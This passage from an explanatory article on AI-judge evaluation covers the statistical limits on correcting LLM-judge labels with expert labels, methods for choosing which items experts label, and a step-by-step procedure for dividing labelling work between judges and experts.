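Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit for judges that are no more accurate than the model they evaluate. If the judge's agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. Correction can therefore at most double the value of the expert labels, however many AI labels the developer adds.

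Suppose, for example, that experts would accept 90% of a model's answers, and the judge agrees with the experts on 90% of them. A judge that accepts every answer would reach this agreement rate but be useless, because its verdict never varies. The most useful judge with the same agreement rate rejects all of the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. Its $\rho^2$ is 0.44, which makes each expert label worth 1.8 labels collected without the judge. If the model's score and the judge's agreement rate stay equal as they approach 100%, this best-case value approaches 2.

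The limit rises if the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, correction can at most quadruple the value of the expert labels. In the earlier example, the judge's 75% agreement is higher than A's 55% win rate, so the limit of two doesn't apply, but the gain was still only 1.3.

In experiments with the leading models of 2024, the multiplier was nearly always below two on multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench, and often far below. It clearly exceeded two only when strong judges graded a much weaker model. Both the judges and the models they evaluate are now much better. Dorner and colleagues add that the limit applies equally to crowd workers who stand in for experts.

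They also suggest ways around the limit, such as using tasks where judging is much easier than doing the work, training judges for the specific task, and choosing better items for the experts to label. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) later pursued the last idea by working out which items the more expensive rater should label. The benefit depends on how often the cheap rater errs, how much the expensive rater's labels vary, and how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread. If a judge is equally unreliable on every kind of item, choosing which ones the experts label can't help much.

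*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) trained classifiers to predict from the text when an AI judge would agree with people, using 39,716 human comparisons of chatbots. The judge agreed 68% of the time overall. By the formula for evenly matched systems, ordinary correction with that judge would be equivalent to adding only about 16% more human labels, so a method that identifies when the judge is reliable could help. These approaches use information that the theorem leaves out, so they don't contradict it.

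### Choosing the items that experts label

Which pairs experts should label depends on how the labels will be used. To improve training data, experts should label the pairs where they have the greatest advantage over the judge. To correct a win rate, they should label a random sample, or at least one in which the developer knows each pair's chance of selection.

Correcting the judge's errors with expert labels can go wrong if the calculation ignores each pair's chance of being sent to an expert. Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 pairs look doubtful, and experts label 200 of these and 100 of the other 4,000. If the judge overrates A by 15 points on the doubtful pairs and by 5 points on the rest, its true average error is $0.2 \times 15 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$ points. A plain average over the 300 labelled pairs gives 11.7 points, because doubtful pairs make up two-thirds of them. Weighting each label by the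 number of pairs it represents fixes this.

When the budget covers only a few dozen expert labels, a random sample may be unrepresentative. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other AI models to choose a more typical one. Those models score every item, and the developer calculates how closely their scores agree with the judge's across the full set. The developer then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one whose level of agreement is closest to that of the full set. Experts label only that subset.

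The team tested this with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, using between 5 and 50 expert-labelled items. The average error in estimating the judge's reliability was 18.7% lower than with random samples, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same precision. On a medical dataset, 25 labels chosen this way were as effective as 50 random ones. If each label takes an expert five minutes at \$500 an hour, that would save about \$1,042.

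A developer chooses a sample only once, however, and in single trials the method beat random selection just 53.8% of the time. It probably helps mostly by avoiding very unrepresentative samples. The advantage was largest with 5 or 10 labels, and in single trials it had almost disappeared by 50 labels. Unell and colleagues also tested ratings rather than preferences between two outputs, and they warn against confusing reliability with accuracy. The method suits a first check of a judge using few labels, but correcting a win rate still requires a random sample.

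### A procedure for dividing the work

The choice depends on how many labels the project needs, what they cost, how well the experts agree, how much harm a wrong label could do, and what the labels are for.

1. Have three experts independently label the same 100 or so pairs, about the minimum for a replacement test. If chance-corrected agreement is below 0.2, improve the instructions or the panel before buying more labels from either source.
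2. Compare the cost of this test with the size of the project. At two minutes per comparison and \$500 an hour, 300 expert labels cost \$5,000. If the project needs only a few hundred labels in total, use experts alone, because a judge is unlikely to save enough to pay for its own test. It makes sense to do this calculation before the pilot.
3. Run the judge on the same pairs, apply the replacement test separately to each criterion, and try both the judge and the experts on planted errors.
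4. If a wrong label could cause serious harm, for example by approving a dangerous dose, have experts label every item of that kind. The judge can act as a second reader, with another expert reviewing any disagreement.
5. If the other labels are for a win rate, use both sources and correct the result. For a 95% margin of error of $m$, the developer needs roughly $0.96(1-\rho^2)/m^2$ expert labels. For a margin of 5 points and $\rho^2 = 0.25$, that is 288, compared with 384 without the judge.
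6. If the labels are for training, let the judge label the kinds of item on which it passed, and send the rest to experts. Use the judge alone only if it passed on every kind of item, the planted errors revealed no consistent blind spot and individual mistakes are cheap.

A judge that works alone still needs occasional checks. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if the chance of asking people about a pair of systems falls to zero, the estimate of that pair's win rate can't keep improving at the usual rate, even if the judge never changes. An expert who labelled 25 random pairs a month would give the developer 300 fresh labels a year.

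The developer should also retest after any change to the judge's model or prompt, or to the kind of question it judges. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for longer text in cheap models but none in the leading ones. Switching to a cheaper judge could therefore introduce a bias that an earlier test had ruled out. Running the new judge on stored expert-labelled pairs costs almost nothing. If the old and new judges give different verdicts on 20% of 300 stored pairs, the margin of error on the change in agreement with the experts is about 5 percentage points.

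Stored pairs can't show how the judge will treat a system that didn't exist when the experts labelled them. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's average error can vary widely between the models it evaluates, so the 7-point correction for one system may be wrong for the next. Each new system therefore needs its own random sample of expert labels.
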